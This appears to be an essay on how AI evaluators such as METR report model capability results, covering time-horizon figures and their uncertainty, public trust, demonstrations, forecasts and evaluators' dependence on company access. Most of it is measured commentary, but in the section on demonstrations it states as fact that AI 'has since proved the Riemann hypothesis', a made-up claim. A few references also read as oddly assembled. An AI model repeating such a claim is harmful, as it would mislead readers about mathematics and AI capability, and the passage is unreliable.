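In December 2025, METR added this result to its page: Claude Opus 4.5, 50 percent time horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes. Someone who knows nothing about METR could easily conclude that Claude can work alone for nearly five hours. A statement for the public might read:

In December 2025, the research organisation METR published test results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. The model ran as an agent that could use tools, and it finished about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person, new to the project, around five hours. The true task length could be anywhere from two hours to twenty. The tasks were self-contained and a computer could check the results, unlike most office work. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed tasks of a little over two hours on the same test, and this length has doubled about every six or seven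 months since 2019. If you use AI for short emails, you will probably notice no change. If you give it programming jobs that take hours, you can expect it to finish more of them than models from summer 2025 did, though its work will still need checking. These results will soon be out of date, so a newer figure will be a better guide after March 2026.

This wording leaves out the 49 minutes because they suggest more precision than METR claims. METR's confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the researcher who wrote METR's list had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The wording includes "new to the project" because the people METR timed were in the position of a freelancer or new hire, and someone who knew the code would be faster.

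The comparison with GPT-5 is the weakest sentence. GPT-5's horizon lies inside the interval for Opus 4.5, so we can't conclude from the two numbers alone that Opus was better. The difference between two models is somewhat less uncertain than these intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Still, the sentence about the trend since 2019 has far more evidence behind it, so an editor who has to cut one of the two should cut the GPT-5 comparison.

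A radio bulletin has no room for a full explanation, and METR argues that evaluators should write the short versions themselves, because otherwise somebody with less context will. For example, they could write, "In late 2025, a leading AI model finished about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person roughly five hours, up from about two hours that summer." This leaves out the uncertainty and the narrow choice of tasks, but it keeps the date, the kind of work and the 50 percent success rate.

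### Whether readers can cope with uncertainty

Evaluators can probably report a range of two to twenty hours without making people ignore the result. The best-known research on this, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. The researchers gave people facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of figures.

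That favours reporting "two to twenty hours" over saying "estimates vary". But the experiments were not about AI, and an elevenfold range might put people off more than the ranges in ordinary statistics do.

Less is known about how to describe the pace of progress. People extrapolate exponential growth so badly that a growth rate on its own will probably mislead most readers. It may be better to tell them that if models can do a task that takes a working week now, and the doubling continues, they will be able to do a ten-week task a year from now. Feedback on a model's true scores may also help, as it did for the trivia players in the study by Kelly and colleagues.

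No experiment seems to have tested statements like the one about Opus 4.5, though one would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give some people the bare score, some the full statement and some nothing, then ask everyone to predict how the model would do on ten everyday tasks on which they had already tested it. Asking the same people again a month later would show how much they had retained. The full statement might even do harm, for instance if people remembered "five hours" and forgot the rest.

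### Trying the strongest tools or reading about them

Shumer and others recommend that sceptics pay for the best tools and use them on real work. This is the most direct way to correct an outdated impression, and it doesn't require anyone to trust an evaluator. It also shows people which of their own tasks AI can do, which they can't learn from any public benchmark.

An afternoon with a better tool shows people how capable it is now, but very little about the trend. The developers in METR's 2025 study mostly used frontier models on real work for weeks, and were still wrong about how the tools affected their speed. Someone who upgrades from a free chatbot to an agent also sees several years of improvement in a day.

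Measurements show the trend much better than hands-on experience does, provided the public gets to see them. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023 but, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, had mainly shared the results with government and AI companies until December 2025. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the public report aims to show what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do". The report covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. These are sensible priorities for a security body, but they leave out everyday uses such as a lettings agent's work on leases.

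Accurate test results can also be a poor guide to how AI performs in real use. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the warning by Bengio and colleagues that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Someone deciding whether to use AI at work should therefore try a good tool on that work. But someone deciding how to vote, or what to study, needs to know the trend, and a few numbers measured the same way each year show that better than more hours with the tool.

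### Demonstrations

A video of an agent building a working app is easier for most people to understand than a time horizon. It also shows things that a score leaves out, such as how much help the agent needed. Mollick's reports on new models are persuasive partly because readers can look at what the model made and judge for themselves.

Vivid examples stay in people's minds whether or not they are typical, and companies choose which ones to show. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten and somebody tries it twenty times, there is an 88 percent chance of at least one success to film. The resulting clip looks just like one from a model that succeeds nine times in ten.

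Gebru and Bender argue in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* that AI companies spent the summer of 2026 showing off their models' hacking and mathematics, and that the press largely went along with it. They say the hacking cases were about poor security, the mathematics was less original than it looked, and talk of models "going rogue" shifted responsibility from companies to products. They were too dismissive of the mathematics, because AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. But their point about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the models are, and a company can mislead people with a genuine success by choosing the task, which attempt to show, and how to describe it.

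METR won't build evaluations that its own researchers find meaningless just because they would provoke strong emotions, though it accepts that there may be a place for communication closer to advocacy. Other evaluators could meet that standard and still use demonstrations. They could say who chose the task, how many attempts they made and what help they gave the model, and show last year's model trying the same task. Showing the older model's attempt would help most, because viewers could compare the two.

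### Whether evaluators should forecast

People mostly want to know about AI's future, and evaluators know the data better than almost anyone. If evaluators refuse to forecast, others with less context will extend their charts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people repeatedly reposting screenshots of METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

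One argument against publishing forecasts is that a bad forecast can discredit a good measurement. METR's original paper extrapolated the long-run trend and predicted that models would reach tasks of a working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. In January 2026, a METR researcher still thought this forecast had done well. By November, models could finish tasks of about a working week. At one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month in a little over seven months, around the middle of 2027. METR's task set had changed in the meantime, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the old forecast now looks much too slow.

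Other forecasts look too fast. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the length of tasks on which models succeed 80 percent of the time inside AI companies. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half at the current pace, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. One forecast underestimated progress on benchmark tasks, while others overestimated what the benchmark meant for real work. Evaluators who publish forecasts should say whether they are predicting benchmark results or performance on real work.

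Forecasts further ahead are even less reliable. METR points out that in one well-known model of AI progress, changing a single assumption about how the trend will curve can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Evaluators can help readers learn how much to trust their forecasts by publishing them separately from measurements, with a range and a date, and returning to them afterwards. Cotra's January forecast of the year's longest time horizon is a good example. It gave a median and a range, and within two months Cotra wrote publicly that it had been much too conservative. Readers could see the original numbers and how far off they seemed.

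### Access and trust

Evaluators need companies' cooperation to test frontier models, at least unreleased ones. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of its model reports by whether the company took part. Of the 15 reports listed in autumn 2026, 12 were done in partnership with the company. The other three covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights for anyone to run.

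The need for access may put more pressure on evaluators than money does, because a company might not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it. METR has taken steps to limit financial pressure. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies for its evaluations and research.

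METR's record suggests that this pressure has not silenced it. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to non-public material, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It published both the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences.

A company can also limit what outsiders learn without influencing the evaluator's opinion. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research speed, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and disclosed that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

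Lorica notes that METR's estimate, a doubling of Anthropic's previous pace, falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Lorica also notes that METR had restricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. A reader can reasonably trust METR's honesty and still be unsure of the number. Evaluators with restricted access should say in the summary, where journalists will see it, what the company supplied and what it removed. Independent tests of the same company's public models would also help, because everyone could see if the results disagreed.

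### For readers who want to keep their own record

People who want to follow AI progress for themselves should save a set of tasks and rerun them on current models about twice a year. Each time, they should record the exact model, the subscription plan, the effort setting and whether it ran in a chat window or as an agent, because they may not remember these details a year later. They should also guess the number of successes before looking at the results. After two or three rounds, comparing their guesses with the results will show whether they tend to expect too much or too little of new models.

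A free plan is fine for this as long as people note it on the folder's label. Once a year, it is worth paying for a month of the best available agent and giving it the same jobs to see how far behind the usual tool is.

Before accepting or dismissing a surprising figure about AI in a news article, a reader can look for the date of the tests, which may be a year or more older than the article. A reader of Sina's story who checked would have found that the developers did most of their work in February and March 2025.
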